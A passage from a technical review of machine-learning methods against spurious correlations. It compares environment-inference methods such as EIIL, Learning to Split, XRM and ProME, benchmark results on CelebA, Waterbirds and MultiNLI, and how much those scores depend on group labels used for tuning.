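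Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make the requirement precise for a linear model with normally distributed data. They measure how much the typical value of a spurious feature, given the stable features, changes between environments. If it doesn't change, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. If it does, the amount of data needed can grow with the inverse square of the change, so halving the change can quadruple the data needed. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

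However, every spurious feature must vary between environments, because environments that differ greatly in one can leave another undetected. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) similarly requires that adding any spurious predictor make the fitted relationship differ between environments. In Bao and colleagues' CelebA experiment, the parts had opposite correlations for 22 of the 38 attributes examined, and the other 16 showed no such reversal.

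Even when the data vary enough to identify the stable features, finding them may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the stable feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can do the same if a hardness assumption they adopt from related problems holds. These are worst cases, so finding stable features in photographs may be easier.

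### When the environments are already the groups

In the CelebA test of Predict then Interpolate, the two environments were women and men. Gender is the spurious feature, so the environment labels already identified the main bias. The split of the women separated dark-haired from blond women, which are two of the four groups that group DRO uses.

Predict then Interpolate's higher worst-group accuracy for gender (90.6%, against 85.6% for group DRO) is therefore not evidence that it can remove an unlabelled bias. The other attributes are a fairer test. Averaged over all attributes, its worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, against 84.3% for group DRO.

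### EIIL: trust the bias of an ordinary classifier

Several methods try to create environments from the pooled data. By the theorem of Lin and colleagues, each must contain an assumption that does the work of the missing labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, assume that an ordinary classifier relies on the spurious feature. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

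1. Train a reference classifier with ERM on the pooled data.
2. Keep it fixed and give each training example an adjustable probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new classifier on the resulting environments with IRM or group DRO.

The penalty measures how much the loss in an environment would change if all logits were scaled up or down slightly by the same factor. It is large in environments where the reference classifier is badly over- or underconfident. A classifier that relies on colour is underconfident on examples where colour predicts the label correctly and very overconfident on the rest, so putting the two groups in separate environments produces a large penalty. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that uses only the spurious feature, this split maximally violates the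 invariance that IRM is designed to find.

On two-class coloured MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, while IRM with the original environments reached 65.5%. An inferred split can be better than a given one because it separates the misleading examples completely, whereas the original environments only contain different proportions of them. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. It worked better on this dataset when the reference classifier had not finished training, probably because networks learn the background early.

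Creager and colleagues tested their assumption by varying the share of wrong labels on the coloured digits. When fewer than 10% were wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour, so the reference classifier used shape, and EIIL failed while ERM did well. With a hand-coded reference classifier that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. This shows that EIIL failed because the reference classifier relied on the wrong feature, and that the second and third steps were sound. The 17.8% in the table above has a similar cause, since the reference classifier used colour when colour was the stable feature.

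### Learning to Split: find the split that generalises worst

Bao and Barzilay do not rely on one fixed classifier. They assume that bias shows up as a failure to generalise between two parts of the same dataset. Their algorithm trains two networks in turn:

1. A network called the Splitter divides the data into a training part and a test part, at random to begin with.
2. A new classifier, the Predictor, learns from the training part and labels the test part.
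3. The Splitter learns to keep the examples that the Predictor got wrong in the test part and to move the others out.
4. The process repeats until the gap in accuracy stops growing.

Two penalties exclude trivial solutions. One keeps the training part near 75% of the data, since a classifier with almost no training data would also fail. The other keeps label proportions similar in both parts. On MultiNLI, the Predictor's accuracy on the test part was 79.4% after a random split and 27.8% after a learned one. In the learned split, most sentences with negation words were contradictions in the training part, while most in the test part were not.

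Group DRO then treats each combination of label and part as a group. Without group labels, even for choosing settings, this gave worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 72.1% on MultiNLI, compared with 64.8%, 41.1% and 60.4% for ERM under the same restriction.

Bao and Barzilay acknowledge two cases where the Splitter fails. If every polar bear in the data stands on snow and every samoyed on grass, no split can reveal the background bias. If some labels are wrong, the Splitter can create a large gap by putting the mislabelled examples in the test part.

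The second failure is severe in the noisy two-feature example. The hardest 75–25 split there puts all the examples in which shape is wrong, 20% of the data, into the test part. A classifier trained on the rest would find shape perfectly reliable, follow it, and get only 20% of the test part right. Isolating the examples in which colour is wrong would still leave it 80% right, because there are so few of them. Group DRO would therefore learn to follow colour, the opposite of what EIIL would learn from the same data. (This calculation is not in the paper, and assumes that the search finds the hardest split.)

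### XRM: two networks that amplify each other's mistakes

Methods based on training mistakes, such as Just Train Twice, usually need group labels to decide when to stop the first network. XRM, from a team again led by Pezeshki, avoids this with two networks that each train on a random half of the data. *Discovering environments with XRM* describes the procedure:

1. Each network also predicts the labels of the half it does not train on.
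2. When a network confidently contradicts a label in the other half, the procedure may replace that label with the prediction. With two classes and a confidence of $p$, the probability of this is $2p - 1$.
3. Both networks go on training with the changed labels.
4. At the end, an example goes into one environment if either network disagrees with its original label, and into the other if both agree.

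In the noisy example, a network that follows colour with 95% confidence disagrees with the label wherever colour does, and each such label then changes with a probability of 0.9. The changed labels agree with colour more often than the originals did, so both networks come to rely on colour even more. The paper calls this an echo chamber. It is meant to make two partly biased networks fully biased, so that their mistakes identify the minority cleanly. The method selects the settings that change the most labels, so choosing them requires no group labels.

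Group DRO reached an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% with XRM's environments and 80.5% with human annotations across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. One XRM run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes, compared with 20 hours for Learning to Split on the same hardware.

XRM assumes that the spurious feature is the one networks learn fastest. Its developers tested this on four versions of coloured MNIST:

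| Stable feature | Shape matches label | Colour matches label | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Using only the stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

The match rates are for the pooled training data, so the first and last versions look identical in training, as do the middle two. XRM succeeded when shape was the stable feature and failed when colour was stable. In the second version, shape was more reliable, but XRM still identified colour as spurious, presumably because networks learn colour faster. XRM's assumption therefore differs from that of EIIL, which failed on coloured digits when shape predicted the label better. According to the paper, one cannot tell from the training data whether to use XRM or ERM.

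### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods change the signal that separates the examples. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, extend the use of prediction errors to systems that change over time. In each training round, they hold the networks fixed while they assign data to environments by the networks' errors, then continue training. The assignments converged quickly to the true environments.

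Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, object to methods that treat simple features as spurious, because these fail when the task changes from reading digits to naming colours. They propose what they call the strong spurious assumption. In their model, the stable feature always matches the label, and the spurious one matches it with probability $\rho$ and has $B$ times the scale. If

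$$(2\rho - 1)^2 B^4 > 1$$

then every minority example lies closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of its own. At $\rho$ = 0.95, the spurious feature needs only about 1.05 times the scale of the stable one. The method uses these stray examples to estimate what each class would look like without the bias, and worst-group accuracy rose by about 20 points on average over ERM. But the model has no noise in the stable feature. If a strong stable feature were sometimes wrong, its exceptions could stray in the same way, and the method could remove the feature it should keep.

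*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the data during training, either once or repeatedly depending on the variant, without a separate reference model. It compares each example's internal features with the average features of every class, and computes how much closer the example is to its own class's average than to the nearest other class's average. The half of the examples with the smaller differences becomes one environment, and the rest become the other. *ProME* proves that small differences mark minority examples if the network's representation separates stable and spurious features well enough.

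Such a split can work even though the minority is far smaller than half the data. In the noisy example, if the differences depended only on colour, the lower half would contain every example in which colour does not match the label. Colour would then match the label in 90% of that half and 100% of the other, the same rates as in the original two environments. ProME's average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. That access was considerable, because ProME uses validation data with group labels to fit its final layer and select its network.

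## Benchmark scores, and what they owe to group labels used for tuning

Many methods that train without group labels, such as ProME, still use them to choose settings, and their published scores can fall by half when the labels are missing. CVaR DRO, Spectral Decoupling and Predict then Interpolate all have published scores on CelebA, so that dataset shows how much the use of labels varies.

### Three CelebA scores that do not form a ranking

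| Method | Worst-group accuracy | ERM in the same paper | Gain in points | Use of group information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 47.2% | 17.2 | tuning |
| Spectral Decoupling, class-specific variant | 83.24% | 40.35% | 42.9 | tuning, including four penalty settings |
| Predict then Interpolate, gender groups | 90.56% | 46.67% | 43.9 | training (gender as the environment) and tuning |

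The first row comes from Liu and colleagues, the second from *Gradient Starvation* and the third from the Predict then Interpolate paper. Predict then Interpolate scores highest, but it used the most group information, because its environments were women and men. It should therefore be compared with group DRO, which also used gender and scored 85.56% in the same experiments. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so if they were the worst group for both methods, Predict then Interpolate classified 163 of them correctly and group DRO classified 154.

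Spectral Decoupling did not use gender in training, but its CelebA variant has separate penalties for blond and non-blond people. This can compensate for the rarity of blond people, an advantage CVaR DRO did not have.

Comparing gains instead of scores does not solve the problem, because gains depend on the baseline. Puli and colleagues, who also used class-specific penalties, reached a similar 81.4% on CelebA, but their ERM baseline was 72.8%, so their gain was 8.6 points, compared with 42.9. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from ERM alone by tuning it with group labels.

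The methods also differ in how much they reduce accuracy on the other groups. Spectral Decoupling lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. CVaR DRO lowered it from 95.6% to 82.5%, which quadrupled the error rate. The figures for Predict then Interpolate are averages over groups instead of photographs, so they can't be used to measure the same loss.

Its results on attributes other than gender are more informative, because neither training nor tuning used them. These are the five attributes on which ERM did worst:

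| Attribute | ERM | Group DRO over gender and hair colour | Predict then Interpolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 0.00% | 0.00% | 91.63% |
| Wearing a hat | 7.69% | 46.15% | 53.85% |
| Chubby | 9.52% | 61.90% | 71.43% |
| Wearing a necktie | 25.00% | 90.00% | 91.44% |
| Sideburns | 38.46% | 84.62% | 91.35% |

Predict then Interpolate beat group DRO on all five, but some groups are tiny. All the scores for hats are multiples of one thirteenth, so its lead over group DRO there is probably one photograph out of 13. Regret minimisation did better than Predict then Interpolate on hats, with 61.54%, and IRM did better on chubby faces, with 76.19%.

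A fair ranking would require running all three methods with the same network, labels and amount of tuning. Liu and colleagues tested only one of the three, CVaR DRO. Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models with a common tuning procedure, but included none of the three methods.

### CVaR DRO on four datasets

CVaR DRO has the most systematic results of the three, because Liu and colleagues compared it with other methods on two image and two text datasets. They tuned every method, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy in brackets.

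| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's early mistakes, closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. CVaR DRO closed 21% by the same calculation, and about half of that came from CelebA.

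On MultiNLI, CVaR DRO gained only 0.1 points in worst-group accuracy. At its best α, 0.5, it trained on the harder half of the data, and the worst group's share of that half shrank steadily during training. Just Train Twice gained 4.7 points, although the worst group made up only about 2% of its error set.

Group DRO is a less reliable upper bound on CivilComments. The test uses 16 overlapping groups, which group DRO cannot handle directly, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four broader ones. They also note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO.

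### What happens when tuning ignores the groups

Liu and colleagues then chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under both ways of tuning.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
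| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, CVaR DRO lost 13.9 points on Waterbirds and 28.3 on CelebA. It then scored below ERM's 72.6% and 47.2%, but that ERM baseline was tuned with group labels. A fairer comparison may be the ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained with default settings, which scored 60.0% and 41.1%. CVaR DRO scored two points higher than these networks on Waterbirds and five points lower on CelebA. Most of its advantage on these datasets therefore seems to depend on the group labels used for tuning.

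Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training. Both make it easier for a network to memorise the training set, and reweighting has little effect once it has done so. Choosing settings by the zero-one CVaR on held-out data would not help, because this is equivalent to using average accuracy.

The Spectral Decoupling paper selects the method's settings by test-environment accuracy for coloured MNIST, worst-group performance for CelebA, and the average of accuracy on normal and adversarially perturbed images for CIFAR. The experiments and searches took about 800 GPU-hours in total. None of these results shows how well the method works when the person tuning it has only data with the same bias as the training set.

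Predict then Interpolate has passed such a test on coloured digits and beer reviews, but only with artificial biases. For CelebA and the cancer abstracts, its developers chose settings by worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by environment and label.

Poor tuning can lower worst-group accuracy by more than any gap between methods. Joshi and colleagues found that a bad choice of settings, even from carefully chosen ranges, can lower it by more than 70 points. To limit this, they tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, reran the best three with three random seeds each, and reported the best average. They used group labels to choose the settings.

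A small number of group labels can be enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with the full validation set, 86.9% with 119 images, and 76.0% with half that many.

Small validation sets are a serious problem when they share the training set's bias, because they then contain very few minority examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately tested this case, using little data and a very strong correlation in both sets, and found that tuning became unreliable. Accuracy measured on so few examples is noisy. If a classifier is 80% accurate on a group and the validation set contains ten examples of it, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 points. When many settings are compared, the one with the best score will then often have scored well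 by chance.

### How much class balancing can explain

Class balancing gives each label equal influence in training and requires no group labels. Idrissi and colleagues found that this simple step could compete with more complicated methods. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, examined three ways of doing it:

- **Subsetting** discards examples from the larger class until both classes have the same size.
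- **Upsampling** keeps all the data but draws examples of the smaller class more often.
- **Upweighting** multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average. In long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed with both methods until it was no better than without balancing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting: the networks repeatedly see the same few examples of the minority group in the smaller class, such as blond men. Stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse, but finding the right moment takes tuning. This may explain why Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned extensively with group labels, got good results from upsampling.

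Whether subsetting helps or hurts depends on which classes contain the minority groups. CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one. Discarding the excess non-blond people keeps every blond man and raises blond men's share of the data from 0.85% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the larger class, landbirds, includes a minority group, landbirds on water. Subsetting keeps about 56 of the 184 images in that group, and its share falls from 3.8% to 2.5%. In the experiments, subsetting was the best of the three on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

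Combining subsetting with upsampling worked better on Waterbirds and CivilComments. This method first discards enough of the larger class to reduce the ratio to 2:1 or 3:1, then upsamples the smaller class to close the remaining gap. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, while subsetting alone reached 74.1% on CelebA.

These CelebA results suggest that class balancing could explain much of the 42.9-point gain of Spectral Decoupling's class-specific variant. Starting from the same 40.35%, a rise to 74.1% would account for 79% of the gain, and a rise to the 67.2% that LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported for class-balanced ERM in 2023 would account for 63%. These shares are rough because the studies used different networks and training settings.

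The penalties do not work in the same way as class balancing, however. The following calculation, which is not in any of the papers, codes blond as +1 and uses the published values of λ and γ. Let $p$ be the probability that a photograph with given features shows a blond person. With unlimited data, the best logit is positive when

$$p\,(0.5 + 0.012 \times 2.5) > (1-p)\,(0.5 - 0.088 \times 0.44)$$

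The classifier then predicts "blond" when $p$ exceeds 0.465, close to the usual threshold of 0.5. Class balancing moves the threshold much further, to about 0.15.

If the network is flexible enough to give each training photograph its own best logit, however, the same settings produce logits of about 4.0 for blond people and −1.55 for everyone else. The decision threshold of zero is much closer to the non-blond value, so the network labels a new photograph "blond" if its logit falls halfway between the two. In this way the penalties can compensate for class imbalance on a finite training set. The drop in average accuracy fits this explanation, since a network that predicts "blond" more readily will misclassify more non-blond people. But the drop doesn't prove it, since group DRO also lowers average accuracy.

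A simple experiment would separate the two effects by comparing class balancing alone, class balancing with the original single-λ penalty, and the class-specific variant. If class balancing alone matched the variant, decoupling would not be needed to explain the gain.

The same effect may explain part of Just Train Twice's success on CelebA. Blond women make up 14.1% of the training data, and Liu and colleagues report that they were 5.42 times as common in the method's error set. They therefore accounted for about 76% of the error set, and blond men for another 9%, so giving extra weight to this set mostly gives extra weight to blond people.

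### Choosing a model without group labels

Worst-class accuracy is the simplest replacement for worst-group accuracy. It is the lowest accuracy on any class, so computing it requires only the ordinary labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the same balancing method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. This is encouraging, but they were choosing between only a few balancing methods and mixture ratios. Choosing α, training length and regularisation strength together is harder.

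Worst-class accuracy also measures the minority groups only indirectly. Men are 5.7% of the blond people in the CelebA training set. If the validation set had the same proportions, raising accuracy on blond men from 47.2% to 88.9% would raise accuracy on the blond class by only 2.4 points. A 2.5-point improvement on blond women would have the same effect. Tuning for worst-class accuracy probably works on CelebA because settings that make a network predict "blond" more readily raise accuracy on both blond men and blond women.

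In the noisy two-feature example, the two classes are equally common and equally difficult, so worst-class accuracy equals average accuracy. The spurious rule scores 95% and the stable rule 80%, so the criterion selects the spurious rule. In the clean version, the stable rule scores 100% and is selected.

A different approach infers the bias and uses it for both training and model selection. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues argue in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* that existing methods depend on group information in two ways. They need group labels to select a model, and they assume that every combination of label and spurious feature occurs in the training data. When some combinations were missing, existing methods did no better than ERM.

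Their alternative extracts information about the bias from a network pretrained without labels, then uses it in a logit adjustment and in a validation score. Logit adjustment generally means adding a fixed term to the logit during training to account for what is already known. In the noisy two-feature example, that term would be 2.94 in the direction of the spurious feature, and the ideal classifier would then have to learn only a weight of 1.39 on the stable feature. Removing the term after training leaves a classifier that uses only the stable feature. This works only if the pretrained network has identified the right feature as the bias, so the method now relies on pretraining to determine what counts as spurious.

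Tsirigotis and colleagues report matching or exceeding the accuracy of leading methods that use bias labels for validation. LaBonte and colleagues also tested the Tsirigotis validation score. It agreed with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, but on Waterbirds it selected plain upsampling, which scored 79.9%, over an alternative that scored 81.1%.

Inferred groups can also replace the real ones in validation, as in Learning to Split. Model selection then depends on the assumption used to infer the groups, and can pick the wrong model if that assumption is false.

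### Benchmarks disagree about the best method

Even with group labels for tuning, the best method on one dataset may do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) analysed scores from SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues' 2023 collection of 22 methods and many datasets. The method rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different contexts, were negatively correlated. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

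Bell and colleagues argue that some of these datasets do not measure resistance to spurious features at all. They propose three requirements. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and datasets with similar difficulties should rank methods similarly. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious feature, they compare two networks on the worst test group:

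$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{inputs, reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{inputs, ERM network})}$$

The reweighted network is trained with equal total weight on each group. If it predicts the worst group's labels much better than the ERM network does, $K$ is high and the spurious feature is a major source of difficulty. The table shows $K$ and the best method for eight of the datasets, based on the researchers' own runs.

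| Dataset | $K$ | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | last-layer retraining | 87.78% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | class-balanced loss | 75.08% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA | 86.98% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | group DRO | 72.53% |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | LISA | 71.09% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | resampling | 80.00% |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | group DRO | 75.58% |
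| NICO++ | −0.47 | focal loss | 37.78% |

Six methods each come first on at least one dataset. LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples, and focal loss gives more weight to examples that the network classifies poorly. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining was best in the published SubpopBench scores, but LISA was best in these runs.

MultiNLI fails the third requirement, because how well it agrees with another dataset does not depend on how similar their $K$ values are. CVaR DRO's failure to improve on ERM on MultiNLI is therefore weak evidence about spurious features. CelebA has the highest $K$, so large gains on it may not carry over to data with milder biases. Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds, because it relies on outside annotators' binary judgements of gender, and say researchers should stop using it as a benchmark.

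For a new dataset, they recommend computing $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their test, this was at least as good as choosing by average scores in five of eight cases. The benefit was often small. On CelebA, it raised accuracy from 87.22% to 87.41%, which is less than the gain from correctly classifying one more image of a blond man in the test set. The procedure also requires group labels, both to train the reweighted network and to identify the worst group when computing $K$.

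### Recent scores with and without validation group labels

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, in validation or not at all. The table shows some of the worst-group accuracies it lists, many of which come from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | – |
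| Last-layer retraining | validation, also used for training | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| DaC | validation | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| CnC | validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | – |
| SAGE | none | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DISC | none | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| ERM | none | 73.2% | 44.6% | – |

SAGE comes within 3.4 points of the best method that uses group labels on Waterbirds and within 3.2 points on CelebA. On MetaShift it scores slightly higher than DaC, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Just Train Twice lost about 40 points on CelebA when tuned without group labels.

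SAGE generates new images instead of reweighting old ones. Within each class, it clusters the training images by their features in a pretrained network. It adapts an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce images of each cluster, and generates as many new images as there are in the training set, with more from rare clusters. It trains a classifier with ERM on the real and generated images together, then retrains the last layer on a second generated set with balanced clusters.

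This avoids one limit of reweighting, which cannot add images to the 56 of waterbirds on land. But the method assumes that images with the same spurious feature lie close together in the pretrained network's representation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a rare cluster may reflect something harmless, such as pose or lighting. The generator and the pretrained network were also trained on large outside datasets, and a fair comparison with CVaR DRO or Spectral Decoupling would have to account for that.

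SAGE's lead over earlier methods without group labels is smaller than its paper reports. The reported lead of up to 7.7 points is SAGE's margin over MaskTune on CelebA. The paper's table omits Learning to Split, which scores 83.3% on CelebA, 2.4 points below SAGE.

ProME averages 87.0% worst-group accuracy with validation group labels, among the strongest results of 2026. Delzer and Bender tested methods under harsher conditions, with scarce data and very few minority examples in the validation set. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method and the only one they compared that did not require group labels. It changes images just enough to flip the classifier's decision, then adds the changed images to the training data. The other methods, including group DRO and last-layer retraining, also had to use labels inferred by an automated tool, which performed poorly with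 complex features and strong imbalance.
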